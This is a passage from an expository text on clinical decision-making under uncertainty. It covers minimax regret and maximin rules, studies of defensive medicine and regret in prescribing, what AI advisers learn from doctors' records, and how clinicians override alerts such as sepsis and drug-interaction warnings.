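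A Bayesian gives each value in the range a probability, forming a prior distribution, and acts on the mean. Someone who considers every value from 0.5% to 6% equally likely gets a mean of 3.25% and waits. Someone who thinks the chance must be either 0.5% or 6% acts if they are more than 64% sure that it is 6%. Manski finds this approach compelling when the prior is credible, but he also cites the statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis can satisfy the axioms of rationality and still be terrible in practice if the prior is inappropriate.

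With two actions, minimax regret gives the same advice as a Bayesian whose mean estimate of the risk is the midpoint of the range, so a Bayesian might object that the method uses a prior without defending it. This objection is strong when there is evidence about where in the range the truth lies. If five large studies put the risk near 1% and one small study allows for 6%, few doctors would treat the midpoint as a fair summary. However, minimax regret limits the average loss without needing a prior. If the range is right, a patient told to wait loses at most 0.5 units on average compared with the best advice.

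A simpler option is to ignore the exertional pain and use the published 3%. Manski attributes this recommendation to psychologists who have found that statistical predictions usually beat doctors' judgement. He objects that 3% is only one possible value in the range, and that an adviser could defend any other value in it equally well. A model that outputs a single probability based on the published factors applies this option without disclosure.

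### How caution depends on the range

Minimax regret takes into account the regret from needless action as well as the regret from failing to act, so it is not a rule of maximum caution. It is sometimes mistaken for one, probably because its name suggests a fear of catastrophe. In the example, waiting is the minimax-regret choice even though the risk could be well above the cut-off. The choice depends heavily on how wide the range is.

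| Range | Midpoint | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 3.5% | 2% | Wait | Wait |
| 0.5% to 6% | 3.25% | Wait | Act |
| 0.5% to 8% | 4.25% | Act | Act |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | Act | Act |

A probability can't be below zero, so with a 4% cut-off, any upper end above 8% puts the midpoint above the cut-off. An adviser that knows very little about a patient will therefore escalate whenever the disease is serious enough to have a low cut-off. Dominitz and Manski (2025) note that someone who knows nothing about the probability should act if the cut-off is below 50% and wait if it is above. For the hospital that lost track of 5% of its patients, the midpoint is 5.35%, so the minimax-regret choice is to work patients up, although going by the 3% rate among the patients it traced would mean sending them home.

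Maximin does not always lead to more treatment either, because the unknown may be the harm from treating. In the earlier blood-clot example, the drugs cut the risk of dying from a clot from 10% to 2%. Suppose the chance of a clot is known to be 20%, but the rate of fatal bleeding in treated patients without a clot could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%. Without treatment, 2% of patients die. With treatment, between 0.8% and 2.8% die. The maximin choice is to withhold the drugs, because the worst case with treatment is 2.8%, compared with 2% without it. The minimax regret choice is to give them, because withholding could lead to as many as 1.2 extra deaths per hundred patients, while treating could lead to at most 0.8.

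Maximin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known over options whose probabilities are not. Milder forms give some weight to the best case. Dominitz and Manski (2024) mention a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. For the chest-pain patient, the work-up scores higher under this rule once the worst case has more than about 64% of the weight.

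Ambiguity aversion can also change when a doctor orders a test. The X-ray in the clot example, which killed 0.2% of patients, was worth doing once the chance of a clot was above 2.5%. Suppose the doctor knows only that the chance is between 0.5% and 4%. At 4%, doing nothing leads to 0.40 deaths per hundred patients and the X-ray leads to 0.28, so a doctor using maximin orders it. A doctor using minimax regret does not, because skipping the X-ray leads to at most 0.12 extra deaths per hundred, while ordering it could lead to 0.16.

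### Splitting similar patients

These results assume that everyone in the same position gets the same advice. A health service could instead work up some of them and send the rest home. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, shows that the share to treat under minimax regret is then

$$\frac{p_U-p^*}{p_U-p_L}$$

For the chest-pain patients, the share worked up is 2/5.5, or about 36%. If the true chance is 6%, the 64% who were sent home lose an average of 0.5 units each, which comes to 0.32 per patient across the whole group. If the true chance is 0.5%, the 36% who were worked up lose an average of 0.875 each, which is also 0.32 per patient across the group. The largest possible regret is 0.32 units per patient, down from 0.5 when everyone waits. A Bayesian who minimises average loss gains nothing by splitting the group, because one action is better for everybody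 unless the mean of the prior is exactly 4%.

Manski compares this to spreading savings across several investments, which protects against putting everything into the worst one. Splitting also produces information. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 such patients and picks 3,640 at random for the work-up, which settles the diagnosis. If 120 of them have the disease, the estimated rate is 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.9%. If the hospital takes that interval as the new range, it can send the next group home. Manski calls this adaptive diversification, and stresses that it doesn't require early patients to make a sacrifice for later ones, because each group gets the split that is best given what is known at the time.

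The obvious objection to assigning care at random is that it treats similar patients differently. Of two people with the same symptoms, one might be sent for tests and the other sent home. Manski replies that treating similar patients alike is clearly right only when doctors know which treatment is better. When they don't know, they aren't knowingly giving either patient worse care, and medical ethics already accepts random assignment in trials on the same grounds. He concedes that individual clinicians may refuse to randomise outside a trial, and is unsure whether guidelines should encourage variation in treatment.

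The reply works better for a health service than for an adviser talking to one person. People in trials have agreed to let chance decide their treatment. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital expects an answer based on their symptoms, and an undisclosed random draw would mislead them even if it lowered the largest regret across the population. A service that wanted the benefits of splitting could get them openly by running a trial.

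The random variation that Miller and Blume found is not a substitute for deliberate splitting. Dominitz and Manski did find, in their 2025 paper, that a flawed model or cut-off sometimes had a lower maximum regret with a small training sample than with an unlimited one, and they suggest that sampling error may work like a crude form of randomisation. But once a hospital has chosen a trained model, it normally gives identical patients the same prediction, so any error affects all of them.

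### Which possibilities and options count

Critics of minimax regret point out that its advice depends on which possibilities the designer includes. For the chest-pain patient, raising the upper end of the probability range from 6% to just above 7.5% changes the advice from waiting to acting. The rule uses only the two ends of the range, which often have the least evidence behind them. Similarly, if the hospital with missing patients assumes that untraced patients are at most three times as likely to have the disease as traced ones, its upper end falls from 7.85% to 3.3%, and everyone should wait.

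The usual defence is that every method needs some such input and that a range makes it visible. Someone who disagrees with "at most three times as likely" can say so and recalculate, but the shape of a prior distribution is harder to dispute. This defence is reasonable up to a point, and it implies that an adviser should report the range and the assumption behind it along with the recommendation.

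A more basic mistake is to apply minimax regret to outcomes instead of probabilities. If the two possibilities are "this patient is sick" and "this patient is healthy", the largest regret is 24 units from waiting and 1 unit from acting. The rule then recommends the work-up for anyone whose chance of disease is above zero, just as it does for a range of 0% to 100%. A designer who set up an adviser this way would discard all the model's information about the patient.

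The advice can also depend on which options are listed. Suppose the hospital adds immediate admission with full treatment, which spares a sick patient the entire loss of 34 units but causes a healthy patient a loss of 1.2 units.

| | Average loss if the chance is 0.5% | Average loss if the chance is 6% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.17 | 2.04 | 0.91 |
| Work-up | 1.05 | 1.54 | 0.88 |
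| Admit | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Admission has the largest regret, so the rule doesn't recommend it. But including it changes the advice from waiting to the work-up, because waiting then compares worse with the best option at 6%. Convex regret had the same flaw in the earlier example with three drugs. Admission arguably does show how much a sick patient could lose by waiting, but it's hard to explain to patients why they should have tests because of an option that nobody recommends. Expected value and maximin avoid the problem because they score each action independently of the others.

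### Judging algorithms by their worst case

Dominitz and Manski also use maximum regret to criticise how machine-learning researchers evaluate their models. The usual practice is to train a model on some of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. In their 2024 paper they object that this tests one model, trained on one sample, against data that may not resemble the patients it will later advise. They would calculate average regret across all the training samples that might have been drawn, repeat this for every population the designer considers possible, and judge the training method by the highest average.

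In their 2025 paper, they apply this to the joint choice of a prediction model and a cut-off, which they call the prediction-threshold problem. They imagine four equal-sized groups of patients, each with a true risk that could be anything from 0% to 100%. Welfare runs from 0, for a sick patient left untreated, to 1, for a healthy patient left untreated. In one version, the groups differ in how much the treatment lowers their welfare, so their cut-offs are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%.

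| Method, with unlimited training data | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
| No data, best single action for each group | 0.20 |
| Correct probabilities, one cut-off for all groups | 0.28 |
| Correct probabilities, a separate cut-off for each group | 0 |
| Simple classifier trained to make the fewest errors | 0.31 |

In the worst case, a hospital with perfect probabilities and one cut-off for everyone could therefore do worse than a hospital with no data. The classifier trained for accuracy did worse still. But when all four groups had a cut-off of 50%, so that both kinds of error were equally bad, its maximum regret was 0.13, the lowest of the simplified models.

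Shared cut-offs are common. American guidelines recommend preventive measures against breast cancer for women whose predicted five-year risk is above about 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for this figure in the documentation. They find it curious that the cut-off doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, which affect how much a woman stands to gain or lose.

The numbers in the table assume that risk could follow any pattern across the groups. If the risk is known never to fall from one group to the next, the maximum regret from correct probabilities with a shared cut-off drops from 0.28 to 0.15. Even this four-group example took more than a billion regret calculations per model, and Dominitz and Manski name computing time as the main obstacle to studying more complex examples. For a large neural network, testing at several hospitals is still the practical choice, as long as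 the test measures losses as well as errors.

### Robust rules for clinical AI

The dermatologists Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* that clinical AI should choose its recommendations using rules that tolerate uncertainty about the probabilities. They say hospital records will always be a poor basis for exact probabilities, because doctors order tests when they are already worried, diagnoses come from billing codes, and practice changes over time. Patients' values are also hard to measure, and patients often form them while talking with the doctor.

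An error in the estimated probability can lead an adviser to recommend the wrong action. If the true difference in expected value between two actions is $\Delta$, and the error in estimating it is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong recommendation is $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a patient whose true risk is 3%, waiting is better by 0.25 units, and an error of one percentage point in the probability shifts the estimated difference by the same amount. An adviser whose errors have a standard deviation of one point would therefore wrongly recommend the work-up about 16% of the time, rising to 31% if the standard deviation were two points. For a patient whose risk is 30%, such errors would almost never change the recommendation.

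Sengupta and Panda propose that an AI system should choose in stages. It would first remove unsafe or unavailable options, then any that are worse than another option under every plausible set of probabilities and values. Next it would treat options as tied if the difference between them is too small to matter clinically. If more than one option remained, it would gather more information, ask about the patient's preferences or, where losses can be measured, use regret to break the tie. They would reserve heavy computation for cases where it could change the decision.

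The proposal is a design argument unsupported by any trial or simulation, and it does not settle what to advise the chest-pain patient. Neither waiting nor the work-up is worse across the whole range, so both survive the second stage. Whether they count as tied depends on the tolerance. They are tied at a tolerance of one unit, because they never differ by more than 0.88, but not at a quarter of a unit. Sengupta and Panda include both maximin and minimax regret among their robust rules, and the two rules give opposite advice for this patient.

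They also want the system to rely on rankings of outcomes where possible, because rankings are easier to obtain than exact values. They acknowledge that calculating regret requires more than a ranking, since regret measures how much worse one outcome is than another. Setting the cut-off also requires more than a ranking. If we know only that a missed disease is worse than a needless work-up, we can conclude that the cut-off is below 50%, but not whether to work up a patient whose risk is between 0.5% and 6%.

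## How regret and fear of lawsuits shape clinicians' decisions

Developers train many medical AI systems on hospital records and compare them with doctors' judgement. A model trained to predict which chest-pain patients doctors worked up also learns the doctors' risk cut-off. If they worked up everyone whose risk was above 2.7%, the model will recommend a work-up for the patient at 3%. That cut-off implies that a miss is 36 times as bad as a needless work-up, although nobody chose that ratio.

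A doctor's cut-off can differ from the one that suits the patient because mistakes harm the doctor too. Defensive medicine is care that doctors order or avoid to lower their own legal risk rather than to help the patient. In the running example, a miss does the patient 24 units of harm. If it also does the doctor an average of 12 units of harm through legal trouble, and the doctor counts both, the cut-off drops from 1/25 (4%) to 1/37 (about 2.7%). Legal risk can also raise the cut-off. If patients sued only over unnecessary care, and each needless work-up did the doctor an average of 1 unit of harm, the cut-off would be 2/26 (about 7.7%).

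### Patients who cannot sue

Defensive medicine is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue. The American military health system is an exception, and Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used it to estimate how doctors treat patients who can't sue. Federal law prevents active-duty service members from suing over care that military doctors give them on a base. Their families and retired members can sue over the same care, and anyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract to the military.

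| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing active-duty patients in military and civilian hospitals would mix the effect of immunity with the effects of other differences between the hospitals. Family members and retirees can sue in both, so comparing their care across the hospitals gives an estimate of those other effects. For example, if active-duty patients received 8% less care in military hospitals than in civilian ones, and family members and retirees received 3% less, the remaining 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of immunity. This assumes that the other differences between the hospitals affect both groups equally.

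Frakes and Gruber studied data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They concentrated on hospital inpatients, whose care carries more legal risk and whose outcomes are easier to observe.

Patients' choice of hospital may be related to how ill they are, which would distort the comparison. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of military hospitals (their appendix lists 15), which patients had no say in. Among people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital, a closure made inpatient care at any military hospital 23% less likely. This gave many active-duty patients the right to sue. The intensity of treatment for active-duty patients in the affected areas then rose by 3% to 4% relative to other patients.

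Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5%. Much of the difference comes from diagnostic testing, including electrocardiograms, scans and endoscopies, which was 22% lower among patients who could not sue. LaPointe reports in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* that the effect was also stronger in states that do not cap damages for harms such as pain. That fits the legal explanation, since doctors in those states have more to lose when a patient can sue.

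The drop in testing does not show how far the doctors' cut-off moved. Moving it from 2.7% to 4% would cancel many tests if many patients have a risk of about 3%, but hardly any if few do.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm from the lighter treatment in outcomes including deaths and readmissions, but NBER notes that these results are "not dispositive". Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days. One extra death per 5,000 admissions would raise that to 0.49%, a change hard to distinguish from chance. Whether the tests were worth ordering would then depend on how many were needed to prevent that death and how much harm they did.

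In the published paper, Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive", and the size of the effect varies with the method. In one check limited to urgent conditions, identified by their high share of weekend admissions, immunity reduced treatment intensity by about 2% to 4%. When they included patients of all ages, the estimates ranged from about 4% to 13%. The effect was in the same direction in every estimate, so the evidence that fear of lawsuits increases care in this system is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

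Other hospitals may differ, because military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and because active-duty patients are healthier than most. Military doctors also treat both patients who can sue and patients who cannot. If they carry habits over from one group to the other, the comparison understates how much fear of lawsuits affects them.

### What doctors say they do

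Surveys make the problem look much larger. For *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (2012), Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues interviewed 877 specialists by telephone, and 60% said they practised defensive medicine. To protect themselves, 59% ordered more tests, 50% made more unnecessary referrals and 30% admitted more patients unnecessarily. Asher and colleagues cite other surveys that put the figure at 46% for Australian family doctors, 75% for English family doctors and 93% for doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania. A 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, cites a meta-analysis that put the worldwide figure at about three-quarters.

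These percentages are compatible with a 5% effect on spending because they count doctors, whereas Frakes and Gruber counted the care that patients received. A doctor who orders one unnecessary blood test a month for legal reasons can truthfully answer yes. Many defensive orders are also cheap. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28% of doctors' orders were at least partly defensive, but those orders made up only 13% of costs. Doctors might have ordered some of those tests anyway, since the 28% includes orders that were only partly defensive.

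Surveys may also overstate how much fear of lawsuits affects doctors' decisions. Only half of the doctors whom Asher and colleagues approached completed the survey, and those who felt strongly about lawsuits may have been more willing to take part. Doctors who want changes to malpractice law also have a reason to blame it for unnecessary tests.

Even where lawsuits are banned, doctors can still face complaints, damage to their reputation and guilt over a missed diagnosis. Some of what they call defensive medicine in surveys may be a response to these, in which case it would continue on a military base. Fear of lawsuits can also be out of proportion to experience. Among 204 doctors in *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, 91% thought that legal claims were increasing, while 14% had been sued.

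An experiment avoids some of these problems. Daniels and Marneffe (2023), in *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, showed 85 Belgian gynaecologists and orthopaedic specialists four filmed consultations each. In one, a woman who is 38 weeks pregnant and has had a caesarean discusses the coming birth. Some doctors saw her ask neutral questions, while others saw her ask for guarantees, question the doctor's experience and mention a neighbour who is a gynaecologist. Her medical condition and the doctor's replies were the same in both versions.

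After each film, the doctors chose treatments from a list and estimated how likely the patient was to sue if something went wrong. Daniels and Marneffe found that doctors were 17 percentage points more likely to choose medically unnecessary care when they perceived a high legal risk. They attribute the difference to that perceived risk, but doctors also rated the critical patients as more anxious, at an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for the neutral patients. Some doctors may have ordered a test to reassure a frightened patient rather than to protect themselves. The doctors were also choosing for patients in a film, so the result may not hold in real consultations.

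### When fear and regret lead to less treatment

Childbirth gave the opposite result from the rest of the military data. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) again used the hospital closures, and also compared births to the same mother under different legal rules. It found suggestive evidence that immunity increased caesareans and treatment intensity, again with no measurable harm. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to have discouraged surgery. One possible reason is that a caesarean can injure the mother and lead to a claim, as in the example where legal risk raised the cut-off to 7.7%.

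Regret can have the same effect without any change in the law. Warfarin prevents blood clots and so lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used Ontario records to find 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed while on the drug. They compared each doctor's other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after it.

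The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed. A doctor who had prescribed it to half of such patients would now prescribe it to about 44%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a 38% reduction in the odds to no change. But the same doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, as often as before, so they had apparently not become warier of drugs in general. The drop in warfarin prescribing was also larger when more time had passed since the bleed, so it was probably not just a reaction to a brief shock.

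Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. This looks like stronger regret of commission than of omission. A bleed can be linked directly to the prescription, whereas an untreated patient who has a stroke might have had one even on warfarin. However, a significant change after a bleed and a non-significant change after a stroke do not prove that the two responses differ.

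The doctors might also have been learning from experience. That explanation is weak if they already knew the bleeding rate from trials with thousands of patients, because one more case should barely change their estimate. It is more plausible if the bleed revealed a problem in the doctor's own practice, such as poor monitoring of the dose. Warfarin would then have been riskier for that doctor's patients, and prescribing less of it would have been reasonable.

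A bad outcome from waiting can also change what doctors do. In a 2012 experiment, Joshua Hemmerich and colleagues gave 132 doctors a simulated patient with an aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgery prevents a rupture but carries its own risk of death. Doctors whose first patient died of a rupture while under observation chose surgery sooner for the next patient, even though they had statistics on the risk of rupture. The second patient's risk did not depend on the first patient's outcome, so the experiment isolates the effect of a bad case better than prescribing records can.

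In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) directly tested whether doctors follow a cut-off and, if so, which kind. They gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising doctors, three written cases of a possible blood clot in the lung and three of acute leukaemia that might relapse. The benefit of treatment relative to its harm varied between cases.

| Benefit relative to harm | Treated the possible lung clot | Treated the leukaemia |
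|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Intermediate | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

More doctors treated when the benefit of treatment was larger, as any version of the threshold model predicts. But expected value favoured treatment in all six cases, so every doctor who went against it did so by withholding treatment. In the low-benefit lung case, where the probability of a clot was 50%, 25 of the 41 doctors withheld treatment. Arithmetic mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because Djulbegovic and colleagues had told participants the cut-off for the intermediate case, and 71% of participants said they knew the principles of decision analysis.

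The participants also rated how much they would regret each kind of mistake. The median ratio of omission regret to commission regret was 0.98 for the low-benefit lung case, which gives a cut-off of about 50%, and 0.5 for the low-benefit leukaemia case, which gives a cut-off of 67%. Cut-offs based on each doctor's own ratings matched 76% of decisions in the lung case and 61% in the leukaemia case, while the expected-value cut-off matched 39% and 20%.

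The regret model did worse in other cases. When treating the leukaemia had a high benefit, it matched 56% of decisions, compared with 88% for expected value. Across all six cases it was only marginally better than expected value, and the model that combines deliberate and intuitive judgement fitted best. The comparison also favoured both models that used regret, because they drew on each doctor's own ratings of the case, while the expected-value cut-off came from published evidence. A doctor who thought that evidence understated the harms would have seemed to be acting on regret even while maximising expected value.

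### Mistakes about who is at risk

Fear of lawsuits and regret can raise or lower the level of risk at which doctors order a test, but neither readily explains why they would test a low-risk patient and send a high-risk one home. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the doctor Ziad Obermeyer found both errors together in emergency testing for heart attacks. They trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients' tests would find a blocked artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, and those tests seldom found anything. They also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients later had a heart attack or died.

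Doctors may have known something about the untested patients that was missing from the records. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that testing rates vary between emergency shifts for reasons unrelated to which patients arrive. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift with a higher testing rate, which suggests that doctors had been wrong to leave such patients untested. Doctors made this mistake partly because they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

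Legal pressure evidently has not stopped doctors from missing heart attacks, which are still a leading reason for malpractice claims. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on this research, Obermeyer says up to 90% of tests are wasted. Lowering every doctor's threshold for testing would add to that waste. Obermeyer proposes testing fewer patients who are predictably at low risk and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients who now go untested.

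Lack of skill can make a doctor look more cautious. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. X-rays went largely to whichever radiologist was available, so differences between radiologists' results were mostly not due to their patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within ten days.

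A radiologist at the 90th percentile of diagnosis rates would diagnose pneumonia in 12.3% of patients, compared with 8.9% for one at the 10th percentile. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if they differed only in their cut-off for diagnosis.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and both diagnose pneumonia in anyone whose probability of having it is above 13%. The skilled radiologist can sort the X-rays into two groups, while the less skilled one also has a doubtful group in the middle.

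| Radiologist | Group | Sick | Healthy | Probability of pneumonia | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Suspicious | 95 | 20 | 83% | Diagnose |
| Skilled | Clear | 5 | 880 | 0.6% | Send home |
| Less skilled | Suspicious | 70 | 40 | 64% | Diagnose |
| Less skilled | Doubtful | 20 | 110 | 15% | Diagnose |
| Less skilled | Clear | 10 | 750 | 1.3% | Send home |

Both radiologists use the same cut-off, but the less skilled one diagnoses 240 patients and misses 10 cases, while the skilled one diagnoses 115 and misses 5. Someone who saw only the diagnosis rates might conclude that the less skilled radiologist was more afraid of missing a case.

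Requiring both radiologists to diagnose about the same number of patients would do more harm. The less skilled radiologist would have to send the doubtful group home, and misses would rise from 10 to 30. If a needless diagnosis counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 6.7, the total loss would rise from about 217 units to 241. Chan and colleagues similarly found that requiring uniform diagnosis rates could leave patients worse off, whereas improving skill could bring much larger gains.

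On average, radiologists weigh a missed diagnosis an estimated 6.7 times as heavily as a false positive, which corresponds to diagnosing disease when its probability is above 13%. The ratio ranges from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th, so the cut-off varies only from about 15% to 11%. Differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Radiologists who read more chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. Less skilled radiologists tended to be more averse to misses, so these two causes of frequent diagnosis often occur together.

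These estimates depend on a statistical model, because patients who recover on antibiotics look much the same whether or not they needed them. Chan and colleagues had to infer the number of false alarms from the pattern of diagnoses and misses across radiologists. The ratio also measures only how radiologists weighed the errors, which could partly reflect concern about their own careers.

### What an AI learns from past decisions

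Suppose a hospital's records show that its doctors work up chest-pain patients whose risk is 3%. If the doctors believe that a missed diagnosis does the patient 36 units of harm, an AI adviser that copies them is applying a judgement about patients' interests. If they put the harm at 24 and add 12 for their own legal risk, the AI will recommend extra scans to protect doctors. Doctors may also work up patients at 3% because they cannot tell them from patients at 6%, and an adviser that can tell them apart need not do the same. A doctor who lost a patient last month may be working up everyone temporarily.

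The orders look the same in all four situations. Researchers could separate the causes only because they had extra information, such as a law that protected some doctors from lawsuits, near-random assignment of patients or the date of a bad outcome. Ordinary training data seldom includes any of these, so a designer who infers a cost ratio from doctors' choices should not assume it represents patients' losses.

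According to LaPointe, Frakes and Gruber warn of a similar problem with guidelines that would shield doctors from lawsuits. If the guidelines were based on prevailing practice, they would include its defensive habits. Frakes and Gruber would instead base them on how doctors treat patients who cannot sue.

Designers can keep a model from learning the doctors' cut-off by training it to predict disease instead of doctors' orders. That works only if the records accurately show who was ill, and doctors' decisions affect those records too. A patient sent home untested may have a heart attack that the hospital never hears about, and a patient who recovers on antibiotics may be recorded as having had pneumonia without ever having it.

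## How clinicians follow or override AI advice

Accurate probabilities and a well-chosen cut-off help a patient only if somebody acts on the advice. In a hospital, a model calculates a score, such as a 5% chance of dangerous disease for a patient with chest pain. If the score is above the cut-off, the software shows an alert. A doctor then follows the alert or decides to override it. The doctor's action may change the outcome or make no difference, perhaps because treatment comes too late.

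The losses at each step compound. If a tool flags 90% of sick patients, doctors act on 80% of those alerts, and treatment works for half of the patients who get it, the tool helps at most 36% of sick patients. It helps fewer if doctors would have treated some of them without the alert.

### How often doctors override alerts

Most evidence on overrides concerns software simpler than AI that warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses when they prescribe a drug. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar range across 23 studies of several kinds of alert. Reviewers in those studies, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked overrides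 against patients' records and published guidelines, and the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed all of them unread would have been right about 93% of the time. That sample covered drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* has the same problem. Doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the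 overrides they reviewed, which could mean that the doctors chose well or that few of the alerts mattered.

One study of outpatient prescribing in Poly and colleagues' review shows how little an override rate reveals by itself.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
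| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but inappropriate overrides were about eleven times as common for kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only the override rate would have missed the difference.

People often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. Ray and Wilson (2026) note that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined. An override can also be a sound decision about a known exception. Still, some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters. The 2025 review cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. It also describes a medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut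 the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily.

### Sepsis alerts

Predictive models can produce just as many unhelpful alerts. The best-known example is a model that Epic, an American health-records company, supplied to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt antibiotics. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the cut-off they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

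Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients whom the model flagged. It identified only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Even if doctors had followed every alert, few patients would have received antibiotics sooner.

Epic later revised the model. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that much of the Epic model's apparent accuracy came from data recorded after doctors had begun to suspect an infection. The model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

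Results for another sepsis system, TREWS, were more encouraging. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation. The study did not randomize response times, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how busy the ward was.

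### When a more sensitive tool catches fewer patients

An invented example shows how a tool that flags more sick patients could end up helping fewer of them. A strict tool flags 90 of 100 sick patients, and doctors act on 80% of its alerts, so they catch 72. A tool with a lower cut-off flags 97 but also produces many more false alarms. Doctors act on only 50% of its alerts, so they catch about 48.

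This calculation assumes that doctors are equally likely to act on an alert whether it is right or wrong. If they can partly tell the difference, the result may reverse. Suppose the strict tool also flags 210 healthy patients and the looser one flags 503.

| | Strict tool | Looser tool, doctors cannot tell which alerts are right | Looser tool, doctors partly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300 | 600 | 600 |
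| Alerts acted on | 240 (80%) | 300 (50%) | 300 (50%) |
| Sick patients caught | 72 | 48 | 87 |
| Healthy patients worked up | 168 | 252 | 213 |

In the last column, doctors act on 90% of the correct alerts and 42% of the false ones. The overall response rate is still 50%, but the looser tool catches 15 more sick patients than the strict one. The two tools would catch the same number if doctors acted on 74% of the looser tool's correct alerts and 45% of its false ones.

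Studies support part of the assumption. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 review, reports that clinicians are more likely to override systems with more false alarms, so the overall response to the looser tool would probably fall. Whether they ignore correct and false alerts equally is less clear, because most studies review only the overrides. The outpatient figures suggest that it varies. Even if every kidney alert that doctors accepted was correct, they acted on at most 24% of the correct ones. For allergy alerts the same calculation gives a maximum of 79%, although doctors accepted the two types about equally often. A hospital that wants to compare two cut-offs therefore needs to measure responses to correct and false alerts separately. (The example also ignores sick patients whom doctors would find without any alert.)

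### How radiologists use an AI's probabilities

An alert shows a doctor only that a score is above some cut-off. An adviser could show the probability instead and let the doctor combine it with everything else they know. In theory, a doctor who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse with this extra information.

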